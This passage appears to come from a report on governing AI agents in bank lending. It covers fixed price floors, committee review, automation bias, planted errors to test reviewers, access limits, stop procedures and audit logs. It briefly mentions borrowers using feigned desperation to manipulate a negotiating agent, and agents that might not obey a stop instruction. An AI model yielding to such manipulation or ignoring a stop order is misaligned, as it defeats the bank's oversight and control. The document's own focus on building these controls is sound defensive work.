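Price floors address a different danger, that a person or an agent gives away too much. The risk function sets the formula, code calculates the lowest margin for each loan, and anyone who wants to go lower must ask a higher authority. A negotiating agent should not be able to change the floor or decide the numbers. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes such a design for haulage contracts, in which ordinary code makes every numerical decision and the language model only writes the messages. It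 cites an earlier experiment in which tactics such as pretending to be desperate improved a negotiating agent's results by 20%. A borrower's finance director could easily try the same tactics on a bank's agent, but they would have no effect on numbers calculated by a formula.

The floor's accuracy depends on the analysis behind it. If the accounts included the warehouse gain, code would calculate a floor of 3.00% for the pump maker, and a manager who negotiated 3.10% would seem to have done well while lending at 0.30 points below cost. When the estimate of default risk is rough, the bank could calculate the floor from the higher end of the plausible range.

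The bank should also record a reason for each concession, in the words of the person who made it. The reason should be specific enough to check after twelve months, such as "We expect €30,000 a year in new currency business" rather than "Important client". With these reasons on record, the bank can compare concessions for similar companies and see, for example, whether managers are more generous to owners from their own town. The record should include offers that clients refused, because without them the bank can't tell whether a discount won the business or the client would have accepted 3.40%.

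## Reviewing and approving a loan that an agent has analysed

The pump maker's file goes to a credit officer and then to the credit committee. In the worst case, nobody has noticed the warehouse sale. The memorandum reports cover of 1.25, attributes last year's growth to demand for industrial pumps and recommends approval. Because it is well written and almost entirely accurate, its one serious mistake is harder to find.

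### What a committee adds

Committee members can bring knowledge that isn't in the file. One may remember another manufacturer that failed after expanding too early, and another may know that the pump maker's biggest customer has stopped paying its suppliers on time. Members can also change the loan, so a bank that judged its committee by the number of refusals would miss most of the committee's work. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) found that at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to small businesses, committees following the normal procedure refused only 0.3% of the applications they decided but changed the amount in 92% of those they approved. The average change, up or down, was 17% of the average request.

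A committee also gives the bank several chances to notice a mistake. If five members read the file independently and each has a 30% chance of spotting the warehouse gain, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If four rely on the fifth to read it, the chance falls to 30%. If all five read it, but less carefully because four others are reading too, each might have only a 10% chance. The committee's chance would then be 41%, which is lower than one careful officer could achieve.

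AI can remove this independence without anyone intending it. If every committee member asks the same assistant to summarise the memorandum, they all rely on the same reading of it. Campbell (2026), in *Beware the AI sycophant and 'cognitive surrender'*, reports warnings from bank leaders and academics that AI programs bolster bad decisions and reduce diversity of thought.

The committee could also once judge an analysis partly by how the memorandum was written. An analyst who didn't understand a company often wrote about it vaguely, and a careless one left figures that didn't match. An agent can write just as clearly about a company it has misread. Text from borrowers raises a similar problem. More credit was misallocated when ChatGPT polished loan applications, according to *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age*, though lenders reduced the harm when they responded by relying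 more on hard information.

### Automation bias and its opposite

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. For example, a credit officer might not ask about one-off gains because the policy check found no exceptions. In a commission error, the person acts on a wrong recommendation despite information that contradicts it. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to ignore a tool's advice after seeing it make mistakes, sometimes even when the tool is clearly more accurate than people.

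Researchers can measure over-reliance and under-reliance on an agent if they know which of its recommendations are right. *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines over-reliance as the share of wrong recommendations that people follow, and under-reliance as the share of right ones that they reject. If an agent recommends approving or refusing 100 loans and is right about 90 of them, researchers would measure over-reliance on the 10 wrong recommendations and under-reliance on the other 90.

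| Officer | Follows the 90 right ones | Follows the 10 wrong ones | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 90 | 10 | 0% | 100% | 90 |
| Usually agrees | 88 | 7 | 2% | 70% | 91 |
| Sceptical | 75 | 3 | 17% | 30% | 82 |

The officer who usually agrees with the agent makes the most correct decisions but lets through seven of the ten errors. Whether the bank should prefer this officer depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. If following a wrong recommendation costs €320,000, the figure used earlier for an error on a €10m loan, and rejecting a right one costs €50,000 in lost business, this officer's mistakes cost €2.34m. The sceptical officer's mistakes cost €1.71m, even though that officer makes nine fewer correct decisions.

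In June, Crosman (2026) reported in *Another potential AI problem* that bank leaders and industry observers feared "automation complacency", in which bored workers miss the mistakes of models that are usually right. The boredom is understandable, because if one draft in 20 contains a material error, an officer who checks every draft thoroughly will find nothing serious in the other 19.

Automation bias and algorithm aversion may affect different parts of the same memorandum. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, such as working out what has gone wrong in an aircraft, where a right answer already exists. Research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns predictions, such as sales forecasts, where everyone is sometimes wrong. Credit analysis involves both kinds of task. A committee might accept the agent's figure for EBITDA without question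 and then dispute its sales forecast. In the pump maker's case, the committee would then miss the serious mistake, which is in the EBITDA.

### What happened when lenders got a machine's advice

The best experiment on credit committees predates language models. Paravisini and Schoar ran a four-month trial at eight BancaMia branches in 2010 and 2011. Each committee consisted of the loan officer who had visited the borrower, the branch manager and one or two credit specialists. The average application was for $1,551, and without a score the committee spent 4.7 minutes on it. The bank had developed a credit score from information that was already in the file. A research assistant in the room assigned each application at random to one of three procedures:

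- the committee decided without seeing the score;
- it saw the score before the discussion;
- it recorded an interim decision, then saw the score and made a final decision.

Without a score, committees failed to reach a decision in 11% of cases and either sent the loan officer back for more information or passed the case to a regional manager. Scores cut these failures by 4.6 percentage points, or about two-fifths. Committees with scores also spent 16% more time per case, with the extra time going mostly to cases that were already slow, which suggests that members weren't using the score as a substitute for thought.

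Three-quarters of the improvement in the third group came before the committee had seen the score. The members had no new information, but they knew they were about to see a score that might conflict with their judgment. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that scores mainly gave committees a reason to make better use of what they already knew, though they can't say exactly why. One possibility is that members were concerned for their reputation as good judges. The pilot branches also had fewer defaults and more profitable loans than similar branches elsewhere.

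This is encouraging, but a score is a single number provided alongside the file, whereas an agent's memorandum contains arguments and may be the only part of the file that a committee member reads. The Colombian committees also included someone who had met the borrower.

A second field experiment shows that overruling a model's recommendations can reduce late payments. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) studied 428 suppliers that let business customers pay later and used a machine-learning model to set each customer's credit limit. Half of the suppliers, chosen at random, received a slider to move the recommended limit up or down. They departed further from the model's recommendations than the others did, and over the next two months their customers' late payments fell by 13% more.

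The benefit came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts, on which the model presumably had the least information. The slider made no measurable difference for listed companies, or for private ones with an account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. It worsened payment performance for customers that many suppliers were competing to serve, although suppliers with the slider also saw a larger rise in orders. The results cover two months of interest-free credit without covenants, and the researchers did not register in advance which groups they would compare. Still, the pattern is plausible. A relationship manager who has visited the pump maker's factory may have good reason to overrule the agent, but a committee that has heard a rival bank wants the deal should be more careful about overruling it.

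Some of what reviewers add may be easy to automate. Harding and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Managers versus Machines*, examined 37,449 ratings of 4,414 business customers at a large American bank between 2010 and 2018. A scorecard, which turns facts about a company into points, produced an initial grade from 1 to 15. A manager who was not responsible for winning business then set the final grade, downgrading customers more often than upgrading them. Algorithms that had the same financial data as the managers and some of the qualitative information reproduced the final grades with more than 95% accuracy.

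That doesn't show that the managers were right or that the bank could do without them. The study doesn't cover whether the borrowers repaid, partly because there were only 359 defaults, and an algorithm that copies a manager also copies the manager's mistakes. The bank also rated each customer more than eight times on average, which would make the grades easy to predict if they seldom changed. The cases the algorithm gets wrong may be the most useful, because they show where a manager knew something unusual or made an unusual mistake.

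Harding and Vasconcelos also found that managers changed the scorecard's grades less over the years. Either the scorecard had improved or the managers had come to rely on it more. If officers start correcting an agent's drafts less, the same two explanations are possible.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

More explanation doesn't necessarily help people judge a model's advice. In an experiment in *From Text to Trust*, people predicted incomes and reoffending using an AI model's recommendations, and some also received a language model's analysis of each case. The analysis made no significant difference to accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, cite several studies in which explanations made people more likely to accept a model's advice whether or not it was correct. A committee that asks the agent to justify its view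 of the pump maker may therefore become more confident without being better informed.

Encouraging loan officers to disagree with the AI looks more promising. *The Power of Disagreement* reports a field experiment with working loan officers. They made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), an interview with Tian Lu, one of the researchers. Officers at the Chinese lender discussed earlier often overruled their AI, but the average effect on profit was close to zero. So the benefit probably comes from examining the advice rather than from rejecting it more often.

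*Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, a registered trial, is closer to the systems that banks now use. The researchers plan to build an assistant from general AI models and a bank's past lending data, and to give it to randomly chosen loan officers. They will compare these officers with officers who work alone and with the assistant on its own, and examine whether officers follow good advice and ignore bad advice. Even this trial concerns individual officers, and nobody seems to have published an experiment in which a credit committee bases its decision on a memorandum written by an agent.

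### Green's argument against relying on human review

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight. Green concludes that most of the evidence suggests people can't reliably do the job these policies give them. Requiring oversight then gives an organisation false confidence in a flawed system and lets it blame a junior employee when something goes wrong. Green writes about governments but says much of the analysis applies elsewhere. In a bank, the blame could fall on a credit officer who had 45 minutes to find one wrong figure in a 40-page credit paper.

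De-Arteaga and colleagues found contrary evidence at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a model scored each call for risk and a worker decided whether to investigate. A technical fault caused the system to display some wrong scores. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even if overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

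These findings are compatible if we consider what the reviewers knew. The hotline workers had the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit. The suppliers in Costello and colleagues' study also seem to have done best where they had private information about the customer. A committee member who has read only the agent's memorandum has nothing to compare it with. Reviewers therefore need their own access to sources of evidence, such as the accounts, the relationship manager or the company itself.

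Green opposes letting algorithms decide alone, and proposes that a public agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before it starts. A bank has no electorate to consult, but its risk function could refuse to count human review as a control until somebody has measured how many errors the reviewers catch. Banks also have a legal reason to do this for loans to individuals, because after the SCHUFA judgment a review that changes nothing might not count as a human decision.

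The EU's AI Act calls for awareness of automation bias, which is a weaker remedy. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that many of the causes lie in the organisation that uses an AI system, and that the Act doesn't deal with them adequately because it focuses on the system's provider. For example, only the bank can give its officers enough time to act on a warning that the provider puts on the screen.

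### Twenty-two seconds a claim

A memorandum for a company like the pump maker might contain 120 factual claims. An officer who reviews it in 45 minutes has about 22 seconds for each. That is enough time to read a claim and judge whether it sounds right, which a fluent claim usually does, but not to find the page of the accounts it came from.

The committee has the same problem. If it considers ten cases in a three-hour meeting, each gets 18 minutes. If agents help analysts prepare twice as many cases and the meeting stays the same length, each gets nine. The bank's most experienced people would then spend half as long on each loan, while twice as many loans would depend on the agent's analysis.

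The bank could hold a second committee meeting. If the agent saves analysts six hours on each of 20 files, it saves 120 hours, and another three-hour meeting with five members would use 15 of them. Senior staff are more expensive and harder to find than analysts, but if the bank can't spare any of the time it has saved, the saving is probably small. The bank could also let individual officers approve more of the small, simple loans, so that the committee has time for the others.

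Reviewers can check some claims more closely than others. Perhaps 15 of the 120 claims could change the decision on the pump maker, including those about EBITDA, maintenance spending, total debt and the value of the factory. A reviewer with 45 minutes could spend three minutes on each. The bank should list these claims itself, because an agent would leave out whatever it had misunderstood.

For the same reason, the bank shouldn't depend on automatic warnings about uncertainty. Sargeant and colleagues discuss two such designs for consumer credit, one that withholds uncertain predictions from the reviewer and one that displays them with a yellow flag. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a probability of default *p* is:

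entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Entropy reaches its maximum of 1 when *p* is 50% and falls to 0 when *p* is 0% or 100%. The researchers prefer the flag to withholding predictions on legal grounds, because withholding them could send applicants from some groups to unaided human judgement more often than others. They are unsure whether the flag would improve decisions.

The flag would almost certainly miss the pump maker's loan. With the warehouse gain in the accounts, the bank's model gives a 1.5% probability of default, which has an entropy of 0.11. Without the gain, the probability is 2.5% and the entropy 0.17. Both would count as confident predictions, because entropy measures how close the predicted probability is to 50% and can't show that one of the model's inputs is wrong.

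### Recording a view before seeing the recommendation

As with the loan terms, the credit officer can write down a provisional view of the company before opening the agent's memorandum. This view might consist of a risk grade, an estimate of cover and the two biggest worries about the company. The officer needs the original accounts for this, because the agent's ratios would already include the warehouse gain.

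The third procedure in the Colombian trial is the best evidence for this step. Recording an interim decision didn't take significantly longer than deciding with the score visible, and the resulting loans were no worse. Committees almost never changed their minds after seeing the score, and never withdrew an interim refusal. This may have been sensible, since the score contained only information already in the file. But people who have committed to a view may also stick to it too firmly, and an agent that has read 60 pages of notes may well have found something the officer missed.

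Researchers often use the same order. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need* (2025), for example, participants judge a loan application from eleven facts before the AI gives its advice. This lets experimenters see what the advice changed, and it would let a bank see that too. The officer should keep the record of the first view unaltered and explain any later change, so that the committee can see both.

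### Linking claims to their sources

An officer can check more of the claims in the memorandum if each one has a link that opens the right page and highlights the passage.

| Time to check one claim | Claims checked in 45 minutes | Share of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes, searching the file by hand | 22 | 18% |
| 1 minute | 45 | 38% |
| 30 seconds, with a working link | 90 | 75% |

These times are assumptions, and there seems to be no published test of whether links help credit officers catch more errors. Links could do harm if officers take them as proof that somebody has checked the claims beside them. The bank can record how often officers open the links, although a click doesn't show that anyone read the page.

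Links help the officer catch invented or miscopied figures, but are much less useful for catching misinterpretations. The link beside the pump maker's EBITDA would lead to the right accounts, where the figures do add up to €10m, but the officer would still have to notice "other operating income" and ask what was in it. It would help if the link for a calculated figure opened the whole calculation, with the note on each unusual item beside that item.

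### Asking for reasons when people agree

In many systems, an officer can accept the agent's recommendation with one click but must write an explanation, and sometimes get a supervisor's approval, to reject it. The extra work may lead a tired officer to accept a recommendation they would otherwise reject. The bank can remove the difference in effort by asking for a reason in both cases.

The officer's reason should mention something they did. An officer who had read only the last page could truthfully write "I agree with the analysis". A reason such as "I compared EBITDA with the cash flow statement and found no one-off items" can be checked, and an officer who tried to write it about the pump maker would probably find the warehouse. Two sentences like this might take three minutes.

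The evidence for requiring officers to explain their agreement is indirect. Lu's experiment suggests that critical evaluation helps, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people showed less automation bias when they were accountable to others, but neither tests such a rule. Officers could also start pasting the same explanation into every file or asking a language model to write it. Code can find repeated sentences, and the committee chair can occasionally ask an officer to explain a reason aloud.

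### Planting errors to test the reviewers

A bank can most directly test whether reviewers notice mistakes by adding some to the agent's drafts. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to their X-ray screens. The bank could alter a few drafts each month, for example by adding a one-off gain to EBITDA or removing a guarantee from the list of debts, and count how many reviewers object.

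Suppose 5% of the agent's drafts contain a material error and reviewers catch 60% of those errors. Then 0.05 × (1 − 0.60), or 2%, of drafts pass review with an error. In 500 loans, 25 drafts would contain an error, reviewers would catch 15, and ten loans would go ahead on a faulty analysis. The bank would have to take the actual error rate from its own tests of the agent.

| Drafts with a material error | Share that reviewers catch | Faulty analyses that pass, per 500 loans |
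|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 10 |
| 5% | 80% | 5 |
| 2.5% | 60% | 5 |
| 2.5% | 20% | 10 |
| 1% | 20% | 4 |

Halving the agent's errors reduces the number that get past reviewers by as much as raising the reviewers' catch rate from 60% to 80%. But if reviewers relax because the agent has improved, and their catch rate falls to 20%, as many errors get through as before. Reviewers would also report fewer errors, so the bank might conclude that everything was going well. At an error rate of 1%, the bank is better off even with inattentive reviewers, so complacency is most dangerous when the agent is good but not very good.

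A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. If they catch 18 of 30 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 42% to 75%. For 500 loans, that means they could miss from six to 14 faulty analyses. The bank should therefore pool the results for a whole team. One officer who misses two errors out of three may have been unlucky, and officers who fear for their bonuses will start looking for the tests instead of for mistakes. As in tests of agents, the true catch rate is probably lower than the measured one.

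Planted errors may also help keep reviewers alert, because those who find an error every few weeks have a reason to keep looking. There seem to be no published trials of this effect in lending. A planted error could go uncorrected and influence a real loan. To prevent this, someone outside the review team should keep a list of the planted errors, and code should block approval of an altered file until staff have restored the original and a reviewer has seen it. For the largest loans, it is safer to plant errors in copies of old files.

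### How junior staff learn to judge credit

All these measures depend on reviewers who can recognise a bad analysis, and agents are taking over the work that teaches people how. Suppose a junior analyst spreads 150 sets of accounts a year and 5% of them contain a disguised one-off gain. After two years the analyst has handled about 15 such cases. If agents do nine-tenths of the spreading, the analyst has handled only one or two and may not think to check for another.

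Two opinion pieces in American Banker suggest that banks should respond by spending more on training. Thomas (2026), in *Banking has an AI blind spot*, complains that banks are rushing to adopt AI while neglecting basic banking education for new staff, executives and boards. The concern about executives and boards is relevant to loan approval because some of them sit on credit committees. Martin (2026), in *AI makes it more important than ever to invest in your people*, expects AI to amplify bankers' weaknesses as well as their strengths. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the European Parliament warned, before the AI Act became law, that people who rely on AI miss chances to gain experience.

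Spreading accounts was never a very good way to learn which borrowers repay. An analyst who works on 50 loans a year with a default rate of 1.5% sees fewer than one default a year, usually long after writing the analysis. A bank can teach this faster from its archive. It could give a trainee 40 old files, 20 of them for companies that later defaulted, and ask for a written judgement on each before revealing what happened. An analyst would need about 27 years of ordinary work to see that many defaults. The trainee should be told that half the companies defaulted, or the exercise will teach them to overestimate how often borrowers default.

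Juniors may need to analyse some accounts by hand to learn how to read them. If they prepare one file in ten without the agent, a bank that handles 500 files a year and saves €1,000 on each gives up €50,000 of its €500,000 annual savings. The juniors can then compare their work with the agent's draft and discuss the differences with a senior officer. Having them only check the agent's drafts would be cheaper, but they might pick up the agent's way of assessing companies, including its mistakes.

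How long a bank stops training analysts also matters. According to *The value of Man in AI and Man*, the Chinese lender mentioned earlier had people make all its decisions from 2016 to 2020, before it relied on AI alone. When it wanted human judgement back, it could presumably still find people who had done the job. A bank that stopped training analysts for 15 years would have to hire credit officers from its competitors, which might have stopped training them too.

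## Assigning responsibility and keeping records

Suppose the committee approves a €10m loan to the pump maker without learning about the warehouse sale, and the company defaults two years later. The relationship manager thought the analyst had read the notes to the accounts, the analyst thought the agent had, and the credit officer thought both had. A bank can prevent most of this confusion by assigning duties before the agent drafts its first memorandum.

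### Duties for one loan

| Duty | Who has it | Line of defence | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own the agent | Head of corporate lending | First | What the bank uses the agent for and how well it works |
| Maintain the policy rules it uses | Credit policy manager | Second | Whether the rules match the written policy |
| Test it independently | Validation team in the risk function | Second | Whether its error rate is acceptable for this use |
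| Sign the memorandum | Credit analyst | First | The content, whoever drafted it |
| Challenge the memorandum | Credit officer | Second | The risk grade and the checks behind it |
| Approve the loan | Credit committee | First and second, if both have members on it | The decision and its reasons |
| Stop the agent | Its owner or the head of credit risk, each acting alone | First and second | Acting on warnings in time |
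| Audit all of the above | Internal audit | Third | Whether the others did their work |

The agent's owner comes from the lending business because IT staff can keep the agent running but can't judge whether it treats a lease correctly. The owner also gains the most from faster loans, so someone else tests the agent and a second person can stop it.

American banks have to create the owner's role themselves. The April guidance on models dropped the term "Model Owner" and explicit duties for the board, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. The Federal Reserve still considers it good practice to name the people responsible for each stage of a model's life, and to have internal audit evaluate this work rather than repeat it. Both practices suit AI agents, which the guidance doesn't cover.

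The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital development agency, IMDA, suggests dividing responsibility by team. Leaders set the permitted uses, product teams build and test the agent, security teams protect it, and users report problems. A bank also needs someone outside the product team to test the agent, because a team that tests its own agent has a reason to pass it.

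The agent's policy rules are easy to neglect. If the bank raised its minimum cover from 1.20 to 1.30 in March and nobody updated them until June, the agent would pass three months of loans against the old limit. Whoever changes the policy should therefore update the agent's rule the same day.

### Answering for a draft someone else wrote

An analyst who signs the memorandum tells the committee that it can rely on the contents, whether the analyst wrote every word, edited a trainee's draft or accepted an agent's. The agent can't take over any of the responsibility, because the bank can't discipline it and a court can't fine it. If analysts answered only for the sentences they wrote themselves, they could reduce their responsibility by writing less.

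The rule is unfair when the analyst had no real chance of finding the mistake. Researchers call this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) defines it as a situation in which the person nearest a system takes the blame for failures the wider organisation produced, such as when an operator approved something they had no means to check. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) credits the idea to Elish, who applied it to the pilots of Air France flight 447.

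People seem inclined to blame the human when a human-AI team makes a mistake. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four experiments in which 1,801 people considered a mistake by a two-member team that processed bank loans. In some versions the team had discriminated against applicants, and in one it had only made a filing error. Nothing in the scenarios showed which member was at fault. Participants held a human member 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI instead of a person. They did so even when they imagined being that human. They also saw the AI as less autonomous than a human teammate, which seems to explain much of the effect.

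The scenarios were imaginary, and the researchers didn't register their plans in advance. The participants' judgments may also have been reasonable, because the human may be the only team member who can refuse to go along with a mistake. But a manager who investigates a bad loan should know about this tendency before deciding that the analyst was careless.

A fairer judgement depends on whether the analyst had the sources and time to check the memorandum, and the authority to refuse to sign it. In the pump maker's memorandum, about 15 claims could change the decision, and each takes three minutes to check. If the head of corporate lending expects analysts to sign four memoranda an hour, they have 15 minutes for each and can check only five of those claims. The head of corporate lending should answer for the other ten. The bank can also let analysts sign while stating what they have not checked,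 such as "I have not checked the factory valuation", so that the committee can decide whether to wait.

### Access limits and stop procedures

The duty table has little effect if the agent's permissions contradict it. For the pump maker's loan, the bank might use three agents with different access.

| Agent | Can read | Can write | Cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | The company's file and public registers | Drafts | Change source documents, risk grades or credit limits |
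| Checking | The same sources and the finished draft | Comments | Edit the draft |
| Operations | The approved terms and the contract | Offers and payments that await release | Send an offer or release funds |

Each agent needs its own identity in the bank's systems. If all three share a login, an investigator can see that "the credit system" changed a figure but not which agent did it. IMDA also recommends linking each identity to a person or department. Staff generally shouldn't be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves, so that an analyst who can't change credit limits can't get an agent to do it for them.

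Read-only access to the sources prevents an agent from replacing a missing valuation with an old one. It doesn't prevent leaks, so the agent that analyses the pump maker should not be able to read a rival's file. Using separate agents for drafting and checking stops an agent from approving its own text, though two agents built on the same model may still miss the same errors.

For offers and payments, a person should have the last word. In July 2026 Singapore's MAS and a group of companies published a design for controlling agents' actions called SAFR, or Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime. Rajah & Tann's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Applied to the €10m payment, it would work like this:

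1. The operations agent states what it wants to do, why, and on what evidence.
2. Software confirms that the agent is on the bank's register.
3. It retrieves the bank's rules for this action, such as a signed contract and a registered mortgage on the new hall.
4. It refuses the action, sends it to a person, executes it, or lets it proceed but flags it for monitoring.
5. It adds the proposed action, the rules and the outcome to a log in which any later alteration would show.

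The bank would set the fourth step so that payments to borrowers are always referred to a person, while requests for missing documents can go out automatically. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) points out that SAFR is not supervisory guidance. SAFR would also not catch the mistake about the warehouse gain, because the payment would comply with every rule even though the analysis behind the approval was wrong.

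The person who releases the money should see the approved terms beside the prepared payment on one screen. IMDA advises against asking people to approve long logs or raw data, which they are likely to accept without checking.

Staff should be able to stop an agent by cancelling its access to the bank's systems, because an instruction to stop works only if the agent follows it. Restarting the agent should be harder and require the validation team's agreement. Staff also need a list of the loans the agent was working on, so they can finish or redo the work.

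A bank that handles 500 files a year and saves six hours on each would have about 60 extra hours of work a week without its agents. Existing staff might manage that for a week with some overtime. For three months, the bank would need one or two more analysts, and it may have let those analysts go. The bank can test whether its staff could cope by switching the agents off for a day every few months and having staff complete real files by hand. They may discover that the old spreadsheet still has last year's policy limits, or that only one person remembers how to use it.

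### What the file has to record

A later reviewer should be able to reconstruct the decision without asking anyone to remember it.

| Record | Entry in the pump maker's file | What a reviewer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version used on the day | Which other files the same version handled |
| Instructions | The prompt, the policy rules and the definition of EBITDA | Whether the agent had the right instruction |
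| Sources | The accounts as received, and the pages the agent opened | What anyone could have known at the time |
| Drafts | Every version in full | When an error first appeared |
| Human edits | The analyst changed "comfortable" to "adequate" | Who wrote each passage |
| Overrides | The officer dismissed a warning about unusual income | Whether someone saw the problem |
| Reasons | "Management expects this income to recur" | Whether the judgement was reasonable |

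The records must also be connected. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes four mortgage agents that handle credit, income, property and the final decision. Each keeps a thorough log in its own database, but nothing links an entry in one to its effect in another, so an investigator who asks why the lender approved a loan gets four unconnected logs. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) recommends a single chain from the user's request through the data, tools and checks to the human approval and final action. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, finds that most logging is static, so it can't show which later results depend on a given fact. For the pump maker, the record of cover should identify the EBITDA figure used, and the record of EBITDA the lines in the accounts.

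A log can record every step in order and still leave out the reasons. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) gives a sample log of a customer refund, with numbered entries for the task, a person's override, two votes in favour and the agent's final action. The log shows who changed the draft and who voted, but not why. A credit committee's log would need at least a sentence explaining each change and vote.

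Asking the agent for its reasons afterwards won't supply the missing information. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) calls such explanations a "post-hoc mirage" and says investigators should rely only on records that the surrounding software made at the time. Rerunning the agent doesn't help much, since it may produce a different draft and the vendor may have withdrawn the old version. A statistical model is easier to preserve. Tiwari stored CredWise's model, data preparation, probability adjustment and decision threshold as separate files and reloaded them to reproduce the results. Years later, a bank that did the same could recalculate the pump maker's 1.5% probability of default.

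The pump maker's loan runs for five years, so the bank should keep the file at least that long, plus the period in which someone could bring a claim. The EU's AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for six months, which would be far too short here.

### Tracing a failed loan

When the pump maker defaults after two years, it has repaid €4m of the new loan and still owes €6m. If the bank loses 40% of that, the loss is €2.4m. An investigator works backwards from the approval:

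1. The committee's minutes give cover of 1.25 as a reason for approving the loan.
2. The memorandum calculates 1.25 from cash of €8.5m and debt payments of €6.8m.
3. The cash figure starts from EBITDA of €10m.
4. The agent's copy of the accounts includes €1m of "other operating income" in that EBITDA.
5. A note in the original accounts explains that the €1m came from the sale of a warehouse.

The error first appeared when the agent copied the accounts, and every later document repeats it. An investigator who stopped at the memorandum would probably blame the analyst who signed it. But even finding the first wrong entry doesn't establish what kind of failure it was.

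| Explanation | What the file would contain | What the bank should do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's error | An instruction to exclude one-off gains, which the agent failed to follow | Search for the same error in other files and retest the agent |
| Policy gap | A definition of EBITDA that doesn't mention one-off gains, which the agent followed | Change the policy and the rule |
| Careless review | A warning about the gain, which an officer with enough time dismissed without a reason | Deal with the officer and check their other files |
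| Bad luck | A correct analysis, with the risk stated and priced | Nothing |

Several of these can be true of the same loan. The agent may have missed the gain, and the officer may also have written "no one-off items" without opening the notes. Bad luck is also a plausible explanation. Even if the bank had known about the gain and lent at a 2.5% annual probability of default, about one such loan in 40 would still have defaulted each year.

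The investigator then has to estimate how much of the loss the error caused, which depends on what the bank would have done with the right figures. The table assumes that the company would have defaulted at the same time in each case and leaves out the interest it would have paid anyway.

| With the right figures, the bank would have | Loss on the loan | Loss due to the error |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | None | €2.4m |
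| Lent €8m with a small policy exception | €1.92m | €0.48m |
| Lent €10m with an exception and a margin of 3.40% | €2.4m, less €72,000 of extra interest | €72,000 |

The same mistake could therefore have cost the bank €72,000 or more than thirty times as much. Past decisions on similar loans offer some guide to which row applies. If the committee usually approved exceptions for cover of 1.10, the error probably mattered less than it first appeared.

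Investigators who know that a loan failed will find the warnings more obvious than they were at the time. The bank can reduce this bias by giving them the files of ten failed loans and ten repaid ones, with the outcomes hidden. If they find careless reviews in eight of the failed files and seven of the repaid ones, the bank has a problem with its reviews, but the carelessness probably doesn't explain the defaults.

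Software can help with the search. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a system to identify the agent responsible for a failure, the earliest decisive step and the type of error. It found the exact step in 91% of 6,257 failures, mostly from deliberately planted errors, but in only 27% of 218 natural failures. The logs of natural failures were longer, with an average of 27 candidate steps instead of six, and the system had fewer of them to learn from. Finding the right agent is easier than finding the right step, according to *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). An investigator could use such tools to decide where to look first, but 27% accuracy is far too low for assigning blame.

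### Vendor contracts and insurance

If the bank bought its agent, much of the evidence may be on the vendor's servers. The contract should give the bank the full logs in a format it can still read after changing vendors. It should also require the vendor to help with investigations and to warn the bank when another customer finds a serious flaw. Before signing, the bank should check that the product can support these terms. IMDA suggests looking for a separate identity for each agent and logs of the tools each one uses, and limiting the agent's job if the product lacks these features.

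Audit rights matter because vendors keep parts of their products secret. For conventional models, the Federal Reserve expects sound banks to validate what they buy even when they can't see the code or data, and lets them use outsiders to do it. A contract for an agent could work the same way, with the bank testing the agent on the bank's own files and an independent examiner inspecting material that the vendor won't show to customers. If the vendor rents the underlying model from another company, the audit right needs to cover that company too, or the bank needs to know that it doesn't.

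Vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees, according to the opinion piece in American Banker about gaps in the guidance on models. If the agent costs €200,000 a year, the bank could recover at most 8% of the €2.4m it lost on the pump maker, or 0.4% of a €50m loss from a flaw that affected 1,000 files. It would first have to prove that the agent caused the loss, and the vendor would no doubt argue that the bank would have made the loan anyway. A bank may do better by negotiating a higher cap for a few failures the vendor controls, such as changing the model without notice or losing the logs.

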